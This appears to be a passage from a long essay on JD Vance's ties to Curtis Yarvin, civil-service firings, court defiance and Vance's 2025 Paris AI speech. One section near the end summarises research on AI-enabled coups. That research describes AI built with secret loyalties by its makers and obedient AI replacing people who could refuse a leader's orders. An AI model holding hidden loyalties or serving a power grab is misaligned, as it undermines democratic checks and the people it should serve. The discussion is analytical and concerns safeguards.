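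The commissioner in that case, Rebecca Slaughter, helped to run an agency, whereas Vance was talking about mid-level staff. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling applies to such staff. Lawfare argues that the soundest reading confines it to "principal officers", the most senior officials, because separate precedents, which the majority didn't cite, cover lower officers and ordinary employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, wrote that civil service laws ordinarily give rank-and-file employees considerable protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the Court left open whether a president can directly remove officials whom agency leaders appoint.

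Others read the ruling more broadly. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law professor at Columbia, noted in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump’s power over the federal bureaucracy* that the majority wrote of a power to remove "subordinates" and listed no exception for the civil service. The Court may yet accept Vance's claim about removal in full, but it hasn't so far.

A ruling can be wrong without being illegitimate. Vance's reason for calling a contrary ruling illegitimate is that voters chose the president, so judges who constrain him are overruling the voters. But voters also chose Congress, which wrote the civil service laws. A judge who reinstates a fired employee is usually enforcing a statute against a president who does not want to follow it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a similar objection in her *Slaughter* dissent, quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's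 power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). She accused the majority of turning the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

The way conservatives won this fight also counts against the idea that a wrong ruling on removal is void from the start. In 1935 the Court ruled that Franklin Roosevelt had illegally fired a trade commissioner, William Humphrey. Supporters of presidential control spent decades arguing that the decision was wrong, and in *Slaughter* they finally got the Court to overrule it. They would not have needed to do that if the decision had never been binding.

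Unitary executive theory covers only the removal of officials. Vance's last claim, that a president may ignore the ruling, requires a different idea, departmentalism, which holds that each branch may interpret the Constitution for itself. In February 2025, the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule appealed to this "long tradition" (quoted in Hannah Arendt Center, 2025) and argued that asking judges to limit their own authority was a normal part of constitutional argument.

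He's right that the tradition exists, but its milder version doesn't justify what Vance wanted. Under that version, a president can refuse to accept a court's reasoning as a guide for future cases but still obey the order in the case he lost. Telling the chief justice to enforce his own ruling means refusing the order, which also lets the losing side decide whether the judgment counts. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University whom Reason quotes, thinks an administration that isn't bound by court orders is ultimately not bound by the Constitution either.

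### How literally to take the 2021 advice

Vance backed away from "every civil servant" on ABC, so his defenders could reasonably say that he had been exaggerating that part for a podcast audience. That explanation is less convincing for his remarks about the courts, because he defended them to Ward more than two years later, in a Senate interview where nobody was urging him on.

Another possibility is that Vance was only making a legal claim about the president's power over staff. His answers in 2024 fit this reading better than his original words do. A lawyer with such a claim would take it to court and, if he lost, look for a better case, but Vance was advising Trump on what to do after losing, "when the courts stop you".

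That leaves the plain reading, that Vance wanted Trump to defy the Supreme Court if it blocked the firings. This fits the podcast and the Politico interview, and his interrupted denial on ABC is weak evidence against it. His call for defiance was limited to that situation, and he hasn't repeated it so directly since taking office. He may have changed his mind, or he may be choosing his words more carefully now that he has to consider the government's lawyers.

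### Fewer staff, weaker protections

The federal workforce shrank by roughly a tenth during 2025, and most of those who left resigned or retired. Many accepted an offer, first made in January 2025, to stop work and stay on the payroll until September. About 75,000 people had taken it by the first deadline.

The administration also changed the rules for some of those who stayed. On his first day back in office, Trump revived Schedule F, the 2020 job category for policy-related posts, and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. The federal Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule in February 2026 and estimated that it would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 per cent of the workforce. People in those posts lose their right to appeal against being fired. The president still had to decide which jobs to reclassify before the rule moved anyone.

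Vance had predicted that the courts would try to block the firing of civil servants. Lower courts often did, but the Supreme Court usually let the administration proceed. In July 2025 it lifted a judge's block on plans for mass layoffs across the government, without deciding whether any particular layoffs were legal. Days later it let the Education Department cut about 1,400 jobs while a lawsuit over the cuts continued.

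A May 2025 order got less public attention but may matter as much to civil servants. It allowed Trump to keep two officials out of their jobs while they sued, one from the National Labor Relations Board and the other from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from fired federal employees. According to The Washington Times (2025), the administration did not cite misconduct as grounds and described both women as obstacles to the president's agenda. A president who controls the Merit Systems Protection Board can weaken job protections without changing the law.

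The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reports that even in the May order, the majority called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire over alleged mortgage fraud, could stay while her lawsuit went on. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case.

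Cook's case comes about as close as any so far to Vance's hypothetical, in which the Supreme Court tells a president he can't fire someone. Trump called *Slaughter* a "BIG WIN", promised to take "appropriate action immediately" about Cook, and said he would keep fighting to remove her. He did not say he would have her removed from the building despite the Court's decision.

### Defiance, delay and evasion

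Critics often use "defying the courts" to describe several different things. Appealing a ruling and criticizing a judge on X are both lawful. The harder cases are those in which the government doesn't comply with an order that is in force.

On 10 February 2025 a federal judge said the administration was disobeying his order to release frozen funds, and *Reason* lists similar complaints over money for medical research and disaster relief. Meanwhile, the administration kept appealing. Amanda Frost, a law professor at the University of Virginia, was deeply worried by its use of power, but she said in WHYY's *What happens if Trump starts ignoring court rulings?* that the executive branch had not at that point claimed a right to violate court orders.

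Reason goes further over TikTok, saying Trump was "openly defying" the Supreme Court when he told the Justice Department not to enforce a law requiring the app's sale or ban. The Court had upheld the law but hadn't ordered the president to do anything, so Trump was disregarding Congress more than the justices.

The administration came closer to defying the courts in deportation cases. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told government lawyers to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan migrants, but the planes went on to El Salvador. The lawyers later argued that his spoken instruction wasn't binding and that the written order didn't cover people who had already left the country. Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, and the administration fought his inquiry on appeal.

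That same month officials deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Maryland man, to El Salvador, although an immigration order forbade it. The Supreme Court said the government must "facilitate" his return. Vance told Douthat that El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, didn't want to send him back, and asked whether the United States was really supposed to exert "extraordinary diplomatic pressure" to retrieve him. This answer was evasive because it relied on a narrow reading of "facilitate". The government brought Abrego Garcia back that June to face criminal charges.

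In these cases, Trump never followed Vance's advice to stand before the country and refuse to comply. Evasion is less visible than open refusal, but it can do similar damage because judges depend on government lawyers to tell them the truth. Courts normally grant officials a "presumption of regularity", meaning they assume that officials have acted properly unless someone shows otherwise. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the kinds of conduct that have led judges to stop assuming this. The administration's non-compliance was continuing in November 2026, when *Constitutional Collision Course* (Perryman and Gilbert, 2026) called on Congress to help judges stop it.

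### Whose plan does it look like?

Trump's October 2020 order is the closest match on civil service rules. Defense One's *'Fire every single mid-level bureaucrat'* describes how the order would have moved tens of thousands of employees in policy-related jobs into posts where they could be fired at will. Joe Biden revoked it before it had much effect. The 2026 rule does nearly the same thing under a different name.

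The rule covers only a small fraction of the civil servants Vance talked about replacing. It keeps their posts as career jobs with ordinary hiring, so it doesn't officially reserve them for "our people", though employees who can't appeal have good reason to comply. But Trump's removal of agency heads in favour of loyalists is close to what Vance had in mind.

The government's record resembles Yarvin's plan in two ways that the 2020 order does not. The Bulwark's essay on Yarvin quotes him predicting that if the whole civil service could retire on full pay, "nine out of ten would take it". The 2025 resignation offer looks like a less generous version of that idea. The administration also closed the foreign aid agency USAID, and Yarvin would rather shut agencies than staff them with friends.

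This record doesn't prove Yarvin's influence, because the policies had other possible sources. The email with the resignation offer had the subject line "Fork in the Road", which Musk had used in 2022 when he gave Twitter's employees an ultimatum. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had his own reasons for closing agencies. WBUR's *How Russell Vought's 'radical constitutionalism' could spark a constitutional crisis* (2025) describes his belief that a president can dismantle any part of the federal government he chooses. Fortune (2024) reported that the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 relied on a $22 million operation to have staff ready for the first day of a new administration.

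Any of these people could have arrived at the same policies without Yarvin, and Trump had his old order to reissue. This supports Max Read's point that a resemblance proves little. Better evidence would be a feature found only in Yarvin's work, along with a sign that an official had taken it from him. The anonymous DOGE advisers provide some evidence of such borrowing, at least among Musk's staff. But the government's policy lacks the features most particular to Yarvin, such as a ruler who treats every court ruling as mere opinion and never has to worry about another election.

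### Yarvin's own verdicts

Yarvin doesn't think the administration carried out his programme either. In the spring of 2025 he told Jamison and Dwoskin that DOGE was like an orchestra of chimpanzees attempting Wagner. He thought it was both too aggressive and not aggressive enough, since it made enemies of federal workers without replacing the system they worked in. He was especially annoyed about the cuts to science, and thought a new regime should win researchers over with more money and less paperwork.

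After a debate at Harvard around the same time, a young critic told Yarvin that Musk was fulfilling the neoreactionary dream. "No, he's not," Yarvin said, and then added, "My answer is, in a way: I wish."

Danielle Allen, Yarvin's opponent that night, told the Post that DOGE's failures came from flaws in his theories, not from Musk's people garbling them. She said that autocratic government doesn't end up serving the public, and that it was odd for Yarvin to complain when that happened. Joshua Tait was a little more sympathetic, pointing out that Yarvin had always been surprisingly hopeful about what a government could achieve, which may be why crude cost-cutting put him off. But Tait also found Yarvin's ambivalence not always coherent, and said, "I think he does own DOGE, regardless of what he says."

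Allen's criticism is hard to assess because DOGE never tried the part of the theory that Yarvin cares about most, a single ruler with complete authority. Tait's is easier to accept. Yarvin spent years telling people to get rid of the civil service, so he can't be very surprised that they started with the firing and skipped the constitutional design. He also has a motive for keeping his distance, since in The Bulwark's view he fears that DOGE's mess will damage his reputation.

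By the end of 2025 Yarvin had given up on the rest of the administration too. The Independent's *Commentator who reportedly influenced JD Vance’s politics calls Trump admin a ‘failure’* reports that he called Trump's second term "a tragedy" in a Substack post of 27 December. He argued that its early energy had come from the prospect of real change and drained away once the administration stopped pushing forward. He wrote that the administration had become "too well-integrated with the permanent government", and he thought only a very sharp conflict or crisis could bring the energy back.

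## The Paris AI speech and its disputed link to neoreaction

On 11 February 2025, two days after his post about judges, Vance gave a speech on artificial intelligence at the AI Action Summit in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the summit with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. Vance didn't mention Yarvin or the civil service. The case for linking the speech to neoreaction depends on how lightly regulated AI might affect the balance of power, and most of the people who make that case were writing about DOGE.

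### What Vance told the summit

Vance began by saying he had come "to talk about AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the subject of the first of these summits in 2023. He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard" (Vance, *Remarks*, 2025). He argued that the United States already had every part of the industry, from chip design to finished applications, and would attract more than half of the roughly $700 billion he expected the world to spend on AI in 2028. He wanted other countries as partners, but wanted the most powerful systems built in America with American chips.

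He mainly complained about regulation, saying that too much of it "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He blamed the European Union's Digital Services Act for making American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He said the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, burdened smaller firms with endless legal costs, and that some had simply blocked European users.

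Vance also argued that restrictions would unfairly help the companies already on top. When a huge firm asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the firm. This is a good question for start-ups that build on another company's model, but it has less force at the top of the industry, where competing requires billions of dollars' worth of chips. A few firms would dominate there with or without regulation, and a law could exempt small companies.

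As examples of AI bias, Vance cited image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He accused governments, businesses and nonprofit groups of using AI to push unpopular social agendas. This accusation is the closest the speech comes to Yarvin's idea of the Cathedral. But Google's image generator had caused a scandal over such images a year earlier, infuriating conservatives who had never heard of Yarvin.

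Vance told workers that AI would "never replace human beings". He expected it to make them more productive and raise their wages, and he promised to include them when the government made AI policy.

Vance was harsher on authoritarian states, which he said had used AI "to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He warned other governments that cheap technology from such regimes would give a foreign master access to their information systems. He didn't name China, but his examples, surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, clearly pointed to it.

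The speech's most quoted line came about halfway through, as printed in The Washington Times (2025): "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", as Hodges (2025) quotes him in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

### How others responded

Vance refused to sign the summit's closing statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. The statement called for open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, reported that scores of countries signed it without the United States. China signed, but Britain also declined. Its Labour government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. Since a Labour government made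 the same choice, refusing to sign is poor evidence of any particular ideology.

European leaders defended their rules but made concessions on red tape. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that people had to be able to trust AI and that common safety rules were good for business, but also promised to simplify the rules. Macron, who wanted much the same thing as Vance on investment, had spent the summit promoting France as a place to build data centres. Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that Macron answered Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug", a reference to French nuclear power.

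AI researchers mostly criticized the summit as a whole. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who had led an international scientific report on the technology's risks, said world leaders had missed a chance to take those risks seriously. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity. Both men wanted more attention to the dangers of AI, a concern Vance had called hand-wringing, and their criticism did not involve neoreaction.

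### The case for a link

One argument is about who ends up in charge if governments leave AI alone. In The UnPopulist's *How Silicon Valley’s Corrupted Libertarianism Is Dismantling American Democracy*, former technology executive Mike Brock traces DOGE to Yarvin's ideas and says Musk's team was moving decisions from officials to algorithms controlled by "a small network of Silicon Valley elites". He calls this a coup carried out with "backend migrations and database wipes" instead of guns.

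Some of the money fits his description. Thiel's Founders Fund and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, both invested in Tlon, the company Yarvin co-founded to develop Urbit. Andreessen Horowitz also invested in OpenAI and in Musk's company xAI. If the federal government declines to regulate companies like these, investors who like Yarvin's work will have more freedom to use a powerful technology as they please. But Google and Microsoft also gain from light regulation, and neither depends on Thiel or Andreessen. It is also hard to predict from what investors read how they would use that power.

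The other, more serious argument is about staff. Vance's 2021 plan needed thousands of people willing to replace dismissed officials and follow Trump's orders. AI might one day do that work instead.

Two essays made versions of this point just before Vance spoke. Salvaggio (2025), in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, accused DOGE of gutting agencies so that it could install AI across the government. Duran then promoted the essay to his readers in The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Playbook and the AI Coup*. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders were more measured in Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*. They described career officials as ballast that slows any new leader who wants to change what the government does. If software replaced most of those officials, they wrote, a president could change the government's behaviour "at the press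 of a button". They accepted that this could also help elected leaders carry out their promises quickly.

In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that the underlying disagreement is over whom government should respond to. People on the centre left and centre right also want AI to make government more responsive, but to the public. On Farrell's account, DOGE's enthusiasts wanted a bureaucracy that responds mainly to the people at the top.

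The fullest version of the argument is in *AI-enabled coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), which isn't about Vance, Yarvin or DOGE. The paper starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. AI that outperformed the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove that check, because a leader could replace people who might refuse with systems built to obey.

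Davidson and his co-authors worry about openly loyal AI, AI with secret loyalties built in by its makers, and a small group getting sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

The obvious safeguards are independent checks for hidden loyalties and limits on any one person's control of the strongest systems. The Paris speech is relevant because a government that regards safety rules as a threat to growth is less likely to impose them. But heads of state might also misuse these systems, so giving the White House tight control of AI in the name of safety would be dangerous.

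It also requires much more capable AI than DOGE had in early 2025. Yarvin, who had little reason to play down the project's ambitions, said a year later that the young people at DOGE "were not operating in a highly AI-enabled way". He isn't an insider, but his account fits better than Brock's or Salvaggio's with the fact that the workforce shrank mainly through resignations and retirements.

### Business conservatism and China

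*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised the Paris speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies without asking the government first. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI mainly as a safety problem. Republicans had made similar arguments about other industries for decades before Yarvin started his blog.

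Competition with China explains most of the rest of the speech. In *J.D. Vance and the Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, Colli (2025) reads the speech as the strategy of a leading power that wants to keep control of an important technology, and warns that such a power will be tempted to say its control is good for everyone. A president with no interest in Yarvin would have the same reasons to want the best chips and models in the United States.

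Deregulation is also compatible with democracy, since an administration could cut every rule on AI and still lose the next election. Vance asked governments to regulate less, while Yarvin wants a monarch with complete authority. Critics could answer that private firms might grow too powerful for elections to matter, but this prediction about the policy's effects wouldn't show that Vance wants them.

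The administration hasn't been consistently hands-off either. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality, which gives the government some say over what those models tell people. The order uses state power against a cultural enemy, much as Vance had recommended on the podcast. It is closer to "seize the institutions" than to Yarvin's advice to stop fighting the culture war.

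Vance's record on big technology companies is mixed. Hodges recalls him describing Big Tech as "fundamentally parasitic". As a senator, Vance praised Lina Khan, the Biden official who brought major competition cases against technology firms. In 2023 he visited striking car workers on a picket line in Ohio, but he opposed the PRO Act, the unions' main bill to make organizing easier.

### Vance between the tech right and the populists

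A month after his Paris speech, Vance spoke at an Andreessen Horowitz event in Washington. His *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025) responded to a journalist who thought the Paris speech had exposed a split between "techno-optimists" and the "populist right". He called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said the tension was overstated.

He thought both groups had a common enemy in 40 years of globalization. In his account, American leaders had assumed that poorer countries could make things while Americans designed them, but the countries that did the manufacturing also became good at design. He called cheap labour, whether abroad or from immigration, a "drug" that let companies avoid innovating. Tariffs and less immigration, he argued, would force firms to invest in better machines, and the workers who used them would earn more.

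Vance cited the cash machine as evidence that workers needn't fear AI. People in the 1970s expected it to replace bank tellers, he said, yet more people now work in customer service in finance than when it arrived. The number of tellers did keep growing for decades, but it has fallen since about 2010 as customers moved to banking online. The cash machine is also a limited comparison because AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most jobs rather than one.

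Vance seemed more worried in a story he told about a Silicon Valley dinner in 2016 or 2017. At the dinner, he argued that people who lost their jobs would also lose their sense of purpose, even if somebody replaced their income. The head of a multibillion-dollar company said he wasn't concerned. When asked what would give people purpose instead, he answered, "Digital, fully immersive gaming." Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave because these people were crazy.

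The audience laughed, and Vance assured them that most people in the room didn't think that way. He thanked Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, praised an Andreessen manifesto about building, and promised lower taxes and less regulation. The speech makes it hard to call Vance an enemy of the tech right, but he also raised a worry that came from the populists and offered the investors tariffs and tight limits on immigration along with the tax cuts.

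### What Yarvin says about AI

Yarvin is much gloomier than Vance about AI's effect on jobs. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Peter McCormack, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he compared AI to a country's discovery of oil. Oil can make a country worse off because a handful of people can produce most of its wealth. Nobody needs the labour of the rest of the population, who then have to get money through politics. Yarvin expects AI to do the same to translators, graphic designers, accountants and lawyers. He said the engineers at his own software company had become "architects" who direct the AI, and that he planned to take Anthropic's model Claude to his family court case.

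Yarvin's solution is to create work artificially. He thinks economic policy should aim to ensure that every healthy adult is needed, and his model is a video game, whose designer adds monsters and tedious tasks because a game without difficulty is no fun. He would let AI produce abundance but ban the products of older technology, such as machine-made shoes and shirts, so that people could make these things by hand. Port inspectors would treat a container of Vietnamese shoes "like it was cocaine", and a shirt might cost $200. He compared the scheme to the guild socialism of William Morris, the Victorian designer, and said more than once that it wasn't libertarian.

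Vance and Yarvin both think that work gives people dignity, that welfare can't replace it, and that cheap foreign labour has already done some of the damage people fear from machines. Both would restrict trade to protect jobs at home. But Vance says innovation raises the value of labour, while Yarvin thinks it is destroying demand for labour. Vance urged the Paris summit not to obstruct new technology. Yarvin's plan would need a state powerful enough to ban sewing machines, so an administration that followed him on AI would regulate the economy far more heavily than the European Union does.

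Yarvin's views on government staff match the critics' fears much more closely. He told McCormack that a new British government could identify the services people rely on, keep the 5 to 10 per cent of staff who provide them, and cut everything else at once. It would copy the old departments' files and emails, then use AI to help a much smaller new team take over. This is RAGE, except that essential services such as import licensing would continue. Yarvin was describing Britain, a year after the Paris speech, and there is no sign that Vance has proposed anything similar.

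### Vance's position since Paris

Vance sounded less sure of himself in his May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat. He said he worried about AI, especially about what chatbots might do to people's relationships, and that he had read a well-known forecast of AI escaping human control. But he doubted the United States could safely pause, because China might carry on.

Meanwhile, the administration was trying to stop states from writing their own AI rules. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, so many Republicans evidently opposed the ban. In December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, and six months later Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were passing more AI laws, often with narrower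 aims such as protecting children from chatbots. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* on a bipartisan House plan to override state laws for a shorter period.

Technology companies have an ordinary reason to want an override, even if moving power from the states to Washington might seem to suit an admirer of one-man rule. Following one national set of rules is cheaper for them than following fifty different state ones.

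By September 2026 some AI companies were asking for federal regulation, and reporters asked Vance about new calls for a pause. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), he said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He didn't say which firms he meant or what he thought they were hiding. He didn't endorse a pause, but he called the development of AI "something that we're concerned by", said he wanted to "regulate smartly", and again pointed to the race with China.

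That is largely the Paris position, with the same suspicion of large firms and the same rival. But Vance now talks about what a regulatory regime should look like, and says he wants Congress and the White House to agree on one so that it will last. That may be difficult. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects the Congress elected in November to want much tougher rules than the administration does, and any bill it passes will have to survive Trump's veto.
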